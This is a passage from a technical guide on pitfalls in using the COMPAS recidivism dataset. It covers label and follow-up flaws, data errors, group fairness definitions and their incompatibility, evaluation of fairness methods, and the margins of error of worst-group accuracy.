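The two-year window is also a problem for papers that present their model as a tool for pretrial decisions. Many cases close well before two years are up. An arrest after the case closes still counts towards the label, even though it belongs to a new case, for which the court would order a new assessment. Bao and colleagues add that the law accepts few reasons for holding someone before trial, chiefly the risks of flight and violent crime. The label also counts minor offences, and it leaves out missed court dates.

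### Measuring time to arrest instead

Survival analysis can handle unequal follow-up without discarding anyone. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) use it in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* to compare Black and white defendants in the same COMPAS risk category. They follow 8,690 people from first release until a new arrest, a return to custody for some other reason, or the end of the records. Someone released in December 2014 counts as arrest-free for as long as the records cover them and then leaves the calculation. The analysis can therefore include both the people who distort the two-year file and the people screened at the same time who had no new arrest.

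On each day with an arrest, Han and colleagues compare the number of arrests in each racial group with the number expected if everyone still under observation faced the same risk, then add up the differences over time. They shuffle the race labels 2,000 times to see how large the summed differences become by chance, taking into account that they test every day of the follow-up.

Among people rated low risk, 492 of 2,179 Black defendants and 409 of 2,362 white defendants had a new arrest. The difference becomes statistically detectable at day 270, once enough arrests have accumulated, but it may well begin earlier. The difference remains when Han and colleagues compare only people with the same score from 1 to 4, and when they move 10% of people between categories in the direction that should weaken it. It also remains when a return to custody is treated as a competing outcome, with the share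 who had a new arrest up to 6.5 percentage points higher among Black defendants.

No racial difference was detected in the medium and high categories. This is weak evidence that there is none, because there are only 799 white defendants in the medium category and 396 in the high category.

The result also differs from that of the chi-squared test, which used the yes-or-no label and found no significant difference across the ten scores. So the choice of outcome and follow-up can determine whether a study of COMPAS finds a disparity. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and support after release may explain the gap, and mention differences in enforcement as another possibility. Their analysis cannot separate these explanations because its outcome is still an arrest.

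### Race, age and criminal history

ProPublica took each person's race from the sheriff's office. According to the *Datasheet*, it is unclear whether defendants reported their own race or someone else chose it for them. Bao and colleagues cite a study of other criminal justice records in which officers recorded race inconsistently for every group except people recorded as Black. The COMPAS files also list Hispanic as a race, so a Hispanic person cannot also be recorded as Black or white, and they have no category for Pacific Islanders. If Broward's records have similar inconsistencies, the white group is probably less clearly defined than the Black group, and some people are recorded as white or Hispanic depending on who filled in the form.

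The age column is wrong for nearly everyone because ProPublica calculated age as of April 2016, when it collected the data, instead of at screening. Barenstein says people may be up to two years younger than the file states, but the dates imply a larger error. Everyone in the corrected file was screened at least two years before April 2016, and those screened in January 2013 were screened more than three years before. The error is similar for everyone, so it should hardly affect how a model ranks people by risk, but it puts some people in the wrong age group. For example, some people listed as 25 or 26 were under 25 when they were screened. Experimenters who group people by age should recalculate it from the date of birth and the screening date before deleting the date of birth.

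Criminal history has the same weakness as the label because it also depends on whom the police arrest. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, who worked as a public defender in New Orleans. In her experience, three past arrests meant little on a Black man's record, because police there arrested Black men all the time for trivial things, but meant a great deal on a white man's. A model given only the number of prior offences has to treat the two men alike. Adding race as a feature would let the model weigh their records differently, but it would learn the weights from new arrests, which come from the same kind of policing.

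Some of the histories and labels belong to the wrong person, because clerks sometimes enter names or dates of birth incorrectly. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75% of them (±1.8 points). At that rate, a test set of 2,112 people would contain about 79 bad matches, about five times the 15 people separating the best and worst of the four ordinary models described earlier.

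### Errors in the COMPAS score

Errors in the score can affect experiments that use it as a feature or a target, as well as audits of the tool itself. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found several people in the Broward data with serious criminal records and the lowest possible score. One man with a score of 1 had a history that included cocaine trafficking and the aggravated battery of a pregnant woman.

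A surprisingly high score may reflect risk factors that are in the questionnaire but missing from the public files, but a surprisingly low score is harder to explain. According to the tool's documentation, only a person's age and age at first arrest can lower the score, and Rudin and colleagues found that the effect of age levels off among older people. They conclude that someone with a long criminal record should not get the lowest violence score unless somebody entered the data wrongly or left some out. They also cite a documented case of a prisoner who was refused parole after an error in his COMPAS inputs. He noticed the error only afterwards, and could not show that it had affected his score because the formula is secret.

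Rudin and colleagues argue that a questionnaire of more than 100 items makes such errors almost inevitable. Equivant, responding to another paper in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, says that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. This weakens the argument but does not refute it. If 1% of entries were wrong, about 75% of people would have at least one error among 137 items. The violence score uses at most 26 items, and about 23% of people would have at least one error among 26.

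Two Equivant employees, Jackson and Mendoza, also replied to the article. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer their reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza said that the formula in the company's guide was an informal description, that the tool counts arrests and not charges, and that every agency using it can already see its variables and logic. The point about arrests has some force because one arrest can lead to several charges, so a record that looks long in the court files may be shorter when counted in arrests. When Rudin and colleagues repeated their analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relation between criminal history and score, so some of the suspicious scores may be correct. The agencies' access does not help defendants, who cannot see the calculation.

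Some odd-looking scores are correct. The tool ignores the current charge, so a person accused of kidnapping who has no earlier record can receive a score of 1.

### Checks to run

Most of these checks take a few lines of code.

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Calculate the base rate for each quarter of screening dates | It should be 35% to 38% in every quarter up to March 2014. Values near 100% after that mean that the 998 people are still in the data. |
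| Repeat the experiment with a cutoff of 15 January 2014 | A different ranking of methods means that the result depends on a few months of data, either through uneven follow-up or through chance. |
| Recalculate age at screening | The age column should be two to three years too high in the corrected file. Count how many people change age group. |
| List people with a score of 1 or 2 and many prior offences | These are candidates for wrong score inputs or wrong matches. Some will be correct, so the list is a reason to look closer and not to delete them. |
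| Combine "Hispanic" with "white", then leave "Hispanic" out | If the result changes, it depends on how officials recorded race. |
| In one group, change a share α of the 0 labels to 1: at random, then among the lowest predicted risks, then among the highest | The smallest α that reverses the finding shows how much unrecorded offending it can withstand. A finding that fails at 1% or 2% holds for arrests only. |
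| Compare the groups by time to arrest, using each person's first period of release in cox-parsed.csv | A gap that appears here but not with the two-year label may come from the choice of follow-up or from the larger sample. |

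## Measuring group fairness

Once an experimenter has fixed the rows and the label, measuring group fairness is mostly counting. The usual measures all come from one confusion matrix per group. For the COMPAS tool's own scores, Barenstein gives these counts in the corrected file:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, score 1–4 | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, score 5–10 | 805 | 349 |
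| New arrest, score 1–4 | 375 | 314 |
| New arrest, score 5–10 | 969 | 330 |
| Total | 3,139 | 2,132 |

A model "flags" a person when it predicts a new arrest. For the COMPAS tool, that means a score of 5 or more.

### Three definitions

Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of every group, regardless of their outcomes. Equalized odds compares people with the same outcome and requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate to match across groups. Predictive parity compares people with the same prediction and requires the positive predictive value to match across groups. In the table, Ŷ is the prediction and Y is the two-year label. Each gap is the value for Black defendants minus the value for white defendants, in percentage points.

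| Definition | What must match | Black | White | Gap | Gap in the two-year file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share flagged, P(Ŷ=1) | 56.5% | 31.8% | 24.7 | 24.0 |
| Equalized odds | False positive rate, P(Ŷ=1 given Y=0) | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Equalized odds | False negative rate, P(Ŷ=0 given Y=1) | 27.9% | 48.8% | −20.9 | −19.7 |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value, P(Y=1 given Ŷ=1) | 54.6% | 48.6% | 6.0 | 3.8 |

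The COMPAS score misses demographic parity and equalized odds by 20 percentage points or more, but comes much closer to predictive parity. Correcting the two-year file barely changes the first two results but widens the gap in predictive values from 3.8 to 6.0 points. If the true predictive values were equal, a gap of at least 3.8 points would occur by chance about one time in twenty in the original file, and a gap of at least 6.0 points less than one time in a hundred in the corrected file. The evidence that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity is therefore weaker than it looked in 2016.

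Some papers report a ratio instead of a difference. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) traces the common threshold of 0.8 to the "four-fifths rule", a guideline for judging discrimination in American hiring. In the corrected file, 43.5% of Black defendants and 68.2% of white defendants have low scores, a ratio of 0.64. Narla also treats a demographic parity gap below 0.1 as acceptable. For risk scores, both thresholds are research conventions without legal force.

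A perfect predictor would flag exactly the people who go on to have a new arrest, 42.8% of Black defendants and 30.2% of white defendants. It would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity but have a demographic parity gap of 12.6 percentage points. A model that flags nobody satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, because its false positive rate is 0% and its false negative rate is 100% in both groups. A small gap on either of these two measures therefore does not show that a model predicts well.

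### The dispute over the COMPAS score

ProPublica based its charge of bias on two error rates, both of which favoured white defendants. Among people with no new arrest, the tool had flagged 44.8% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it had given low scores to 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants.

Northpointe replied with a technical report, which equivant's *Response to ProPublica* summarises. Northpointe mainly objected that ProPublica's statistics did not account for the two groups' different base rates. It preferred to measure how often a given rating turned out wrong. In the two-year file, 37% of the flagged Black defendants and 41% of the flagged white defendants had no new arrest, so on this measure the tool slightly disadvantaged white defendants. Among people with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white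 defendants had a new arrest.

Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had not reported accuracy, which was similar for the two groups. The objection was fair for the two-year file, but the accuracy gap is twice as wide in the corrected file.

Flores and colleagues, two criminal justice academics and a court official, published a separate rejoinder in 2016. They argued that a risk score should be judged by whether it is calibrated across races, and found that COMPAS is. They used the uncorrected file, but the comparison between races changed little when Barenstein redrew several published charts of rearrest by score with the corrected file.

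Calibration compares the groups' reoffense rates at each score, while predictive parity pools all scores from 5 to 10. If a larger share of flagged Black defendants than flagged white defendants score 9 or 10, their positive predictive value will be higher even when each score corresponds to the same reoffense rate in both groups. This difference in score distributions probably accounts for much of the 6-point gap.

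The defence that COMPAS scores are calibrated also holds better for race than for sex. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) reports that among people with a score of exactly 5, the recorded rearrest rate was 49.5% for men and 38.7% for women. A judge who interprets a 5 the same way for both sexes will overestimate the risk for women.

The choice of cutoff matters to both sides because a different cutoff would change all the rates in the table above. In the two-year file, people with a new arrest start to outnumber people without one at a score slightly above 5. In the corrected file, Barenstein finds that this happens only at about 7. Most people with a score of 5 or 6 therefore had no new arrest, but ProPublica's cutoff counts them all as predicted rearrests.

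### Why both criteria cannot hold at once

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the dispute has an arithmetical core. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p* (written *b* in the earlier formula for PPV). Of these people, *pN* have a new arrest, and the model flags a share 1 − FNR of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* have no new arrest, and the model flags a share FPR of them. The ratio of correct flags to wrong flags is therefore:

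$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{(1-\text{FNR})\,p}{\text{FPR}\,(1-p)}$$

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

This holds for any group and any yes-or-no prediction, because it only rearranges the four cells of the confusion matrix. The corrected base rates are 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. With unrounded inputs, the identity gives:

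- Black defendants: 0.749 × 0.831 × 0.721 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.433 × 1.058 × 0.512 = 0.235

If a tool had predictive parity and equal false negative rates, only the first factor would differ between the groups. The false positive rate for Black defendants would then have to be 0.749 / 0.433 = 1.73 times the rate for white defendants. For example, with a positive predictive value of 53% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 43% and 25%, close to the rates that ProPublica objected to. The actual ratio is 1.91, so the difference in base rates alone can produce most of the disparity.

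Equalizing the error rates would also leave a disparity. If the tool had equalized odds, with false positive and false negative rates of 35% in both groups, a flagged Black defendant would have a 58% chance of a new arrest and a flagged white defendant a 45% chance. Northpointe could fairly call that tool biased, because officials would be detaining white defendants on weaker grounds.

A classifier can satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect, which makes both error rates zero and the positive predictive value 100% in each group. Neither condition is close to being met in the COMPAS data. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities, with calibration in place of predictive parity and average scores in place of error rates.

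### What the identity leaves open

The identity rules out matching all three rates between the groups, but two of them can match. For instance, if the rates for white defendants stayed the same and Black defendants had the same positive predictive value (48.6%) and false positive rate (23.5%), the tool would have to miss 70% of the Black defendants who have a new arrest, up from 28%. Models that meet two such criteria often do so by making worse predictions for one group. Zehlike and colleagues note an earlier finding that this amounts to making some predictions at random.

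The identity also provides no reason to prefer one criterion over another. The choice depends on what the prediction is for and who is harmed by each kind of error. The base rates in the identity are also calculated from arrests, not offences.

Measuring the gaps between groups does not explain where they come from. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) tries to explain them by asking what a person's COMPAS score would have been if the person's race had been different. It reports no direct effect of race and no indirect effect through the charge or prior record. It does report an effect of 23 to 28 percentage points on the chance of a score above 5 through spurious paths, meaning unmeasured factors connected with both race and the score.

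The raw difference between Black defendants and everyone else is 25.4 points. Dividing it into parts adds less than it seems to, because the two zeros follow from the causal diagram that Rho and colleagues assumed, which has no path from race to the score. They drew the diagram partly with an algorithm and partly from background knowledge. If police arrest Black people more readily, race affects the prior record and the diagram is wrong. A different diagram would divide the 25.4 points differently.

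The question of size has a better answer. Papers often treat fairness criteria as pass or fail, but what usually matters is how large the violations are. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that for a calibrated score, the violations add up to a fixed total:

$$\underbrace{\omega_0\delta_0+\omega_1\delta_1}_{\text{gaps at the same outcome}}+\underbrace{\sum_z\omega_z\delta_z}_{\text{gaps at the same score}}=\text{MSE}\times\big[P(\text{Black}\mid Y{=}1)-P(\text{Black}\mid Y{=}0)\big]$$

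Here δ₀ is the difference between the average scores of Black and white defendants with no new arrest, and δ₁ is the same difference among defendants with a new arrest. δ_z is the difference between the two groups' rearrest rates at score *z*. The weights ω are larger where there are more people and where the two groups are more evenly mixed. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. "Calibrated" here means the scores are right on average for the whole population, not necessarily for each group.

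Their formula also covers yes-or-no predictions, so it applies to the corrected counts. Each rating is treated as the overall rearrest rate of the people who received it, 53.0% for flagged people and 24.5% for the rest, which gives a mean squared error of 0.215. Black defendants make up 67.6% of the people with a new arrest and 54.7% of the people without one, a difference of 0.129. The unfairness budget is therefore 0.215 × 0.129 = 0.0278. It is split almost evenly between gaps at the same rating (0.0134), which Northpointe's side cared about, and gaps at the same outcome (0.0143), which ProPublica cared about.

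A more accurate score has a smaller budget. Giving everybody the same risk of 37.7%, the base rate for the two groups together, would produce a budget of 0.0304. Using all the information in the COMPAS ratings reduces that by only about 9%. Without much better predictions of rearrest, a fairness method on these data can do little more than move unfairness from one measure to another.

Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the budget. A model could be unfair to Black defendants at low scores and to white defendants at high scores and still have a total near zero, so a paper should also report the separate gaps.

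### How researchers test a fairness method

A fairness method can act on the training data, the training objective, or the decision threshold after training. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* compares 18 models, including examples of all three approaches on the same 5,278 COMPAS rows.

Four ordinary models trained on COMPAS have accuracies between 66.3% and 67.1%, with demographic parity gaps of 22 to 26 percentage points. None of the four uses race as a feature. Adding race to gradient boosting raises the gap only from 22.2 to 23.0 points, so leaving race out does little to reduce the gap. Age and the number of prior offences carry most of the same information as race.

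To change the data, the study uses reweighing, which gives each training example a weight so that race and the label are no longer associated:

$$w(a,y)=\frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

In the corrected file, defendants with a new arrest would get a weight of 1.25 if they are white and 0.88 if they are Black. Defendants without a new arrest would get 0.89 if they are white and 1.09 if they are Black.

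The study adds a penalty to the log loss of a logistic regression, equal to η times the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. A larger η gives more weight to reducing this difference and less to predicting individual outcomes accurately.

The study keeps the gradient boosting model fixed and varies its cutoff, using the same cutoff for both races. A high cutoff flags few people in either group, so the gap between them is small.

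Researchers usually plot accuracy against the gap, with one point per model. A model is worth considering if no other model is both more accurate and closer to parity. The table gives some of these points. Its last column shows a deliberately crude baseline that tosses a weighted coin for each person, uses the ordinary gradient boosting prediction on heads, and predicts "no new arrest" on tails. Changing the coin's weight can produce any gap from 0 to 22.2 points.

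| Model | What changes | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Coin-toss accuracy at the same gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | nothing | 66.5% | 22.2 | 66.5% |
| Gradient boosting, reweighed | data | 65.7% | 19.6 | 64.9% |
| Logistic regression, η = 3 | objective | 66.0% | 19.2 | 64.6% |
| Logistic regression, η = 30 | objective | 61.5% | 13.1 | 60.9% |
| Logistic regression, η = 100 | objective | 57.5% | 6.4 | 56.8% |
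| Gradient boosting, higher cutoff | threshold | 63.1% | 12.6 | 60.6% |
| Gradient boosting, much higher cutoff | threshold | 55.9% | 3.1 | 54.8% |
| "No new arrest" for everybody | everything | 52.9% | 0 | 52.9% |

The fairness methods only slightly outperform the coin-toss model. With η = 30 or 100, the advantage is less than one percentage point, or about 13 to 15 people out of 2,112. The higher cutoffs look better, but they were chosen on the same people used for testing, which inflates their results. Nobody would deploy the coin-toss model, but it is a useful baseline because a method that cannot clearly beat it has reduced the gap mostly by discarding information.

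The figures also cover only one measure. In their own experiments on COMPAS, Elzayn and Goldin recalibrated each model and measured all the parts of the unfairness budget. When they gave the models more features, error and total unfairness fell together, closely following the predicted line. Methods from two standard fairness packages tended to reduce one kind of unfairness and increase another, and the total grew because the models became less accurate. A penalty on the score gap among people with a new arrest had the same effect, narrowing that gap but worsening calibration. The identity implies that total unfairness rises when accuracy falls, and the experiments add evidence that common methods lose enough accuracy for the rise to matter.

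Zehlike and colleagues developed FAIM, a method meant to compromise between the criteria. It calculates the score changes needed to satisfy each of three criteria separately, namely calibration, equal average scores among people without a new arrest, and equal average scores among people with one. It then mixes the three adjustments in proportions the user chooses. On COMPAS the overall changes were negligible, because only a few people near the cutoff moved between low and high risk. The clearest effect was at a score of 5, where the calibration adjustment moved all the women to low risk, in line with their rearrest rate of 38.7%.

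Zehlike and colleagues blame the small effect on a bad underlying model. They are right that COMPAS predicts poorly in the middle of its range, where accuracy rarely exceeds 60%. But they also expect at least 90% accuracy at scores of 1 and 10, which treats a score of 10 as a near-certain prediction. COMPAS scores are deciles that rank people relative to one another, so a score of 9 is not meant to indicate a 90% chance of rearrest.

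### When eight people decide the result

Changing the threshold is popular because it works on a finished model, and many methods set a different threshold for each group. Narla tested one such method, ThresholdOptimizer from the Fairlearn package, on 1,235 people from the filtered file of 6,172. The method seemed to fail when Narla asked for demographic parity. The largest gap between any two racial groups rose from 0.545 to 0.714 for logistic regression and from 0.568 to 0.714 for a random forest, and fell only from 0.857 to 0.571 for gradient boosting.

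The last three values, 0.714, 0.857 and 0.571, match 5/7, 6/7 and 4/7, which suggests that they come from a very small group. The test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and Narla confirms that one of these two groups had the highest or lowest value in every COMPAS result. The apparent improvement for gradient boosting could come from changed predictions for two people.

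Narla then repeated the comparison on groups with at least 30 people in the test set, which still covers 1,227 of the 1,235:

| Model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.385 | 0.187 |
| Random forest | 0.202 | 0.163 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.361 | 0.200 |

The method now helps all three models, though none gets below 0.1. Accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points. The largest gap across all six racial groups in COMPAS therefore depends mostly on a handful of people, and the conclusion of a paper that reports it can reverse when they are left out.

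ThresholdOptimizer makes some of its decisions at random, so Narla got different results from identical runs until the seed was set in the prediction step as well as in the models. In Narla's set-up, the method also chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for people with and without a new arrest, while the original models used the default cutoff. The before-and-after comparison therefore mixes the effect of this new goal with the effect of the fairness constraint. Narla did not run a model with the new goal and no constraint, which would have helped separate the two effects.

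### The accuracy ceiling

No method predicts the two-year label much better than any other. The best-known evidence comes from Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. They recruited people online, with no training in criminal justice required, and showed them short descriptions of 1,000 Broward defendants that gave each defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal history. Twenty people judged each defendant, and the majority vote was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same defendants. Dressel and Farid also trained a logistic regression on only age and the number of previous convictions, which reached 66.8%.

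Besides complaining about the number of inputs, equivant objected that Dressel and Farid's study had no external validation sample. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that a two-feature model is as good as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid fitted their model to Broward defendants and tested it on other Broward defendants, whereas Northpointe did not build COMPAS for this dataset. The two-feature model might do worse in another county. The objection does not affect the accuracy ceiling, because even models fitted to Broward defendants reach only about 67% accuracy.

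*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the human half of Dressel and Farid's study under similar conditions and got nearly the same result, but found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The advantage was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Dressel and Farid's participants were told, but judges rarely get such immediate feedback. Algorithms also did better when both sides had more information about each defendant. The human result on COMPAS therefore holds up, but it is a poor guide to how judges compare with risk tools. It is better evidence that the few columns used in the experiment contain little information about who will reoffend.

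More recent models have not measurably improved accuracy. The ordinary models in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* are within one percentage point of Dressel and Farid's two-feature model, and Narla's best reached 68.6% on a smaller test set, which is within sampling error of 67%. Better algorithms are unlikely to help much, because much of what determines whether someone is arrested within two years happens after the screening and so cannot be included in the features.

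This ceiling makes it hard to rank fairness methods. In the 2026 comparison, the logistic regression with η = 3 looks better on a plot than the reweighed gradient boosting model, but it classifies only seven more people correctly, and its parity gap is less than half a point smaller. Plain logistic regression classifies one more person correctly than the small decision tree, but its parity gap is 2.3 points larger. Anyone who cares even slightly about parity would choose the tree, and a different random split could easily reverse the order.

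The ceiling also makes the accuracy lost to fairness look large or small depending on the rows. In the 5,278 rows, replacing gradient boosting with a model that flags nobody lowers accuracy by 13.6 points and removes the parity gap completely. In the corrected file, replacing the COMPAS tool with a model that flags nobody achieves the same parity but lowers accuracy by only two points. For white defendants, it raises accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. A retrained model would probably do somewhat better than the tool on the corrected file, but flagging nobody would still be a high baseline.

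An experimenter who reports a fairness gain on COMPAS with almost no loss of accuracy should include the model that flags nobody and the coin-toss mixture on the same plot. It also helps to give differences as numbers of people as well as percentages, and to show each group's false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value next to the headline gap. If a method narrows the parity gap by flagging fewer people of every race, the false negative rates will show it.

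## Measuring worst-group accuracy and its margin of error

Group fairness measures compare groups with one another. Worst-group accuracy looks only at the group that a model predicts least accurately. If 𝒢 is the set of groups and group *g* has *n*<sub>g</sub> people in the test set, then:

$$\text{WGA}(f)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

The term in brackets is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Training methods usually use the loss instead, because accuracy changes in jumps as predictions cross the cutoff. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) defines the worst-case risk as the largest average loss in any group. Minimizing that risk during training corresponds to maximizing worst-group accuracy.

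### The floor and the gap

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, separate two goals: high accuracy for the worst group, and low disparity, meaning a small difference between the best and worst groups. Three simple predictors on the corrected file show how far the two can diverge:

| Predictor | White | Black | Gap (points) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
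| COMPAS tool | 68.9% | 62.4% | 6.5 | 62.4% |
| Flag nobody | 69.8% | 57.2% | 12.6 | 57.2% |
| Toss a fair coin for each person | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The coin satisfies equalized odds and closes the accuracy gap, but only by making worse predictions for everybody. Flagging nobody also satisfies equalized odds, though it lowers accuracy for Black defendants by five points. The COMPAS tool has higher worst-group accuracy than either.

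Worst-group accuracy also does not measure the gap between groups. A model with 80% accuracy for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants would outscore the tool despite a 17-point gap. Whether that is acceptable depends on how fairness is defined. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish equality, where performance is the same for every group, from sufficiency, where performance is good enough for every group. Requiring a minimum worst-group accuracy fits sufficiency.

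Worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap between groups both treat false positives and false negatives the same. A model could be 65% accurate for both Black and white defendants even if most of the people it wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend were Black and most of the reoffenders it missed were white.

### How the choice of groups decides the number

Two papers can train similar models on COMPAS and report worst-group accuracies more than 20 points apart. Zhai and colleagues use four overlapping groups (white defendants, all other defendants, men and women), so each person belongs to two. With ordinary training, their model reached 69.3% average accuracy and 68.8% worst-group accuracy. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) uses twelve groups, one for each combination of race (three categories), sex and two-year label.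 With ordinary training, its model reached 67.9% average accuracy and 47.1% worst-group accuracy.

The average accuracies differ by 1.4 points and the worst-group accuracies by almost 22, so most of the worst-group difference must come from the groups. Some may come from model selection. From each run, Zhai and colleagues kept the training epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which for COMPAS appear to be the test data. Selecting this way raises their worst-group figure. Zeng and colleagues selected their ordinary model by its overall validation performance.

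Gardner and colleagues use a grouping between these two, with four non-overlapping race-by-sex groups. On the same predictions, crossing race with sex can lower worst-group accuracy but never raise it. For example, the accuracy for all women is a weighted average of the accuracies for white women and other women, so one of those two must be at or below it. The same is true of any further division of the groups.

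Dividing by outcome has an especially large effect because it separates the two kinds of error. Among people without a new arrest, accuracy is 1 minus the false positive rate. Among people with one, it is 1 minus the false negative rate. In the corrected file, the COMPAS tool has these accuracies:

| | No new arrest | New arrest | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 76.5% | 51.2% | 68.9% |
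| Black | 55.2% | 72.1% | 62.4% |

Splitting the groups by whether defendants had a new arrest lowers worst-group accuracy from 62.4% to 51.2%, even though the predictions are the same. The worst group is now white defendants with a new arrest. Before the split, the tool's higher accuracy on the 70% of white defendants without a new arrest hid its low accuracy on the rest. Ordinary training has a similar problem. When the features are weak predictors, the more common outcome is the prediction most likely to be correct, so in a group with a low rate of new arrests, the model misses many of the people who have one.

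Flagging nobody gives a worst-group accuracy of 57.2% when the groups are Black and white defendants, but 0% once they are also split by outcome, because it is wrong about everyone with a new arrest. A coin toss would be right about half the time in every group, so the 47.1% is slightly worse than chance for that group. Changing the cutoff can also change the result. Flagging more people raises accuracy among those with new arrests and lowers it among the rest, so a higher worst-group score may not mean that the model predicts risk any better.

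### Margins of error

The usual 95% margin for an accuracy *a* measured on *n* people is:

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Zhai and colleagues trained on 5,049 people, which leaves 2,165 people in the two-year file for testing. The table applies the formula to a test set of that size. The last two group sizes are estimates scaled up from counts in ProPublica's filtered file, which has 482 white women and 144 women recorded as neither Black nor white.

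| Group | People in the test set | Accuracy | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 2,165 | 69% | ±1.9 |
| Women | about 419 | 69% | ±4.4 |
| White women | about 170 | 69% | ±7 |
| Women of other races, rarer outcome | at most about 26 | 47% | ±19 or more |

Zeng and colleagues put only 20% of the people in their test set, so their smallest group probably had at most about 17 people, which gives a margin of error of at least ±24 points. They do not state the group sizes, but their worst-group accuracy of 47.06% equals 8/17 to two decimals. A group of 34 or 51 people could give the same percentage, so the worst group may not have been the smallest. Even with 51 people, the margin would be ±14 points.

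The formula fails for very small groups and for accuracies near 0% or 100%. If a model is right about all four Native Americans in a test set, the formula gives a margin of zero. Gardner and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed from exact binomial probabilities. For the four Native Americans, it runs from 40% to 100%. For 8 correct predictions out of 17, it runs from 23% to 72%.

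Himmelreich and colleagues use these margins in two tests of whether every group reaches a required accuracy. The "optimist" test assumes that every group does and looks for evidence against it. The "pessimist" test assumes that some group does not and requires evidence that all of them do. With 69% accuracy on 419 women, the pessimist test would accept that accuracy for women is at least 65%. With 8 correct predictions out of 17, the optimist test would not reject a minimum of 66%, while the pessimist test could confirm only 27%. Passing the optimist test is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when a group is small, and an experimenter could pass it by testing on few people.

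### Why the minimum comes out too low

Even if each group's measured accuracy is an unbiased estimate, the lowest of them is biased downwards, because it tends to come from a group whose accuracy the test set underestimates by chance. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 67% in every group and that 1,443 test people, 20% of the two-year file, are divided equally among the groups. The expected measured worst-group accuracy is then about 64.5% with four groups and about 60% with twelve.

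Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, find the same problem in the usual summaries of differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst group. In simulations that divided 5,000 people among 5 to 150 groups, every summary they tested exaggerated the differences. They warn that a researcher who adds a fairness constraint in response to such a false alarm may lower performance for every group.

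The bias also makes methods harder to compare. It is small when a model is clearly least accurate on one large group, and largest when the model is equally accurate on all groups, because any of them can then have the lowest measured accuracy by chance. If a method evens out accuracy across groups, its measured gain in worst-group accuracy may therefore be smaller than its true gain.

Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the people in the test set, does not remove this bias. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 groups with identical true performance and calculated ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups. None of the intervals contained the true value, zero. After a correction for the noise from both the original sampling and the resampling, over 99% of the intervals contained it, but the correction applies only to the variance, not to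 the minimum.

A simple way to avoid selection bias in the reported worst-group accuracy is to find the worst group on validation data and then report that group's accuracy on the test data. The chosen group may not truly be the worst, however.

### Seeds and splits

A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as a neural network's starting weights and the order of the examples. Zhai and colleagues trained each method ten times on COMPAS with different seeds but kept the same 70/30 split. Their interval for the average accuracy of ordinary training is ±0.19 points, a tenth of the ±1.9 points that comes from testing on 2,165 people. The ±0.19 interval measures only how much the result would change if someone retrained the model using the same training and test sets. More seeds would shrink it further without adding any evidence about other defendants.

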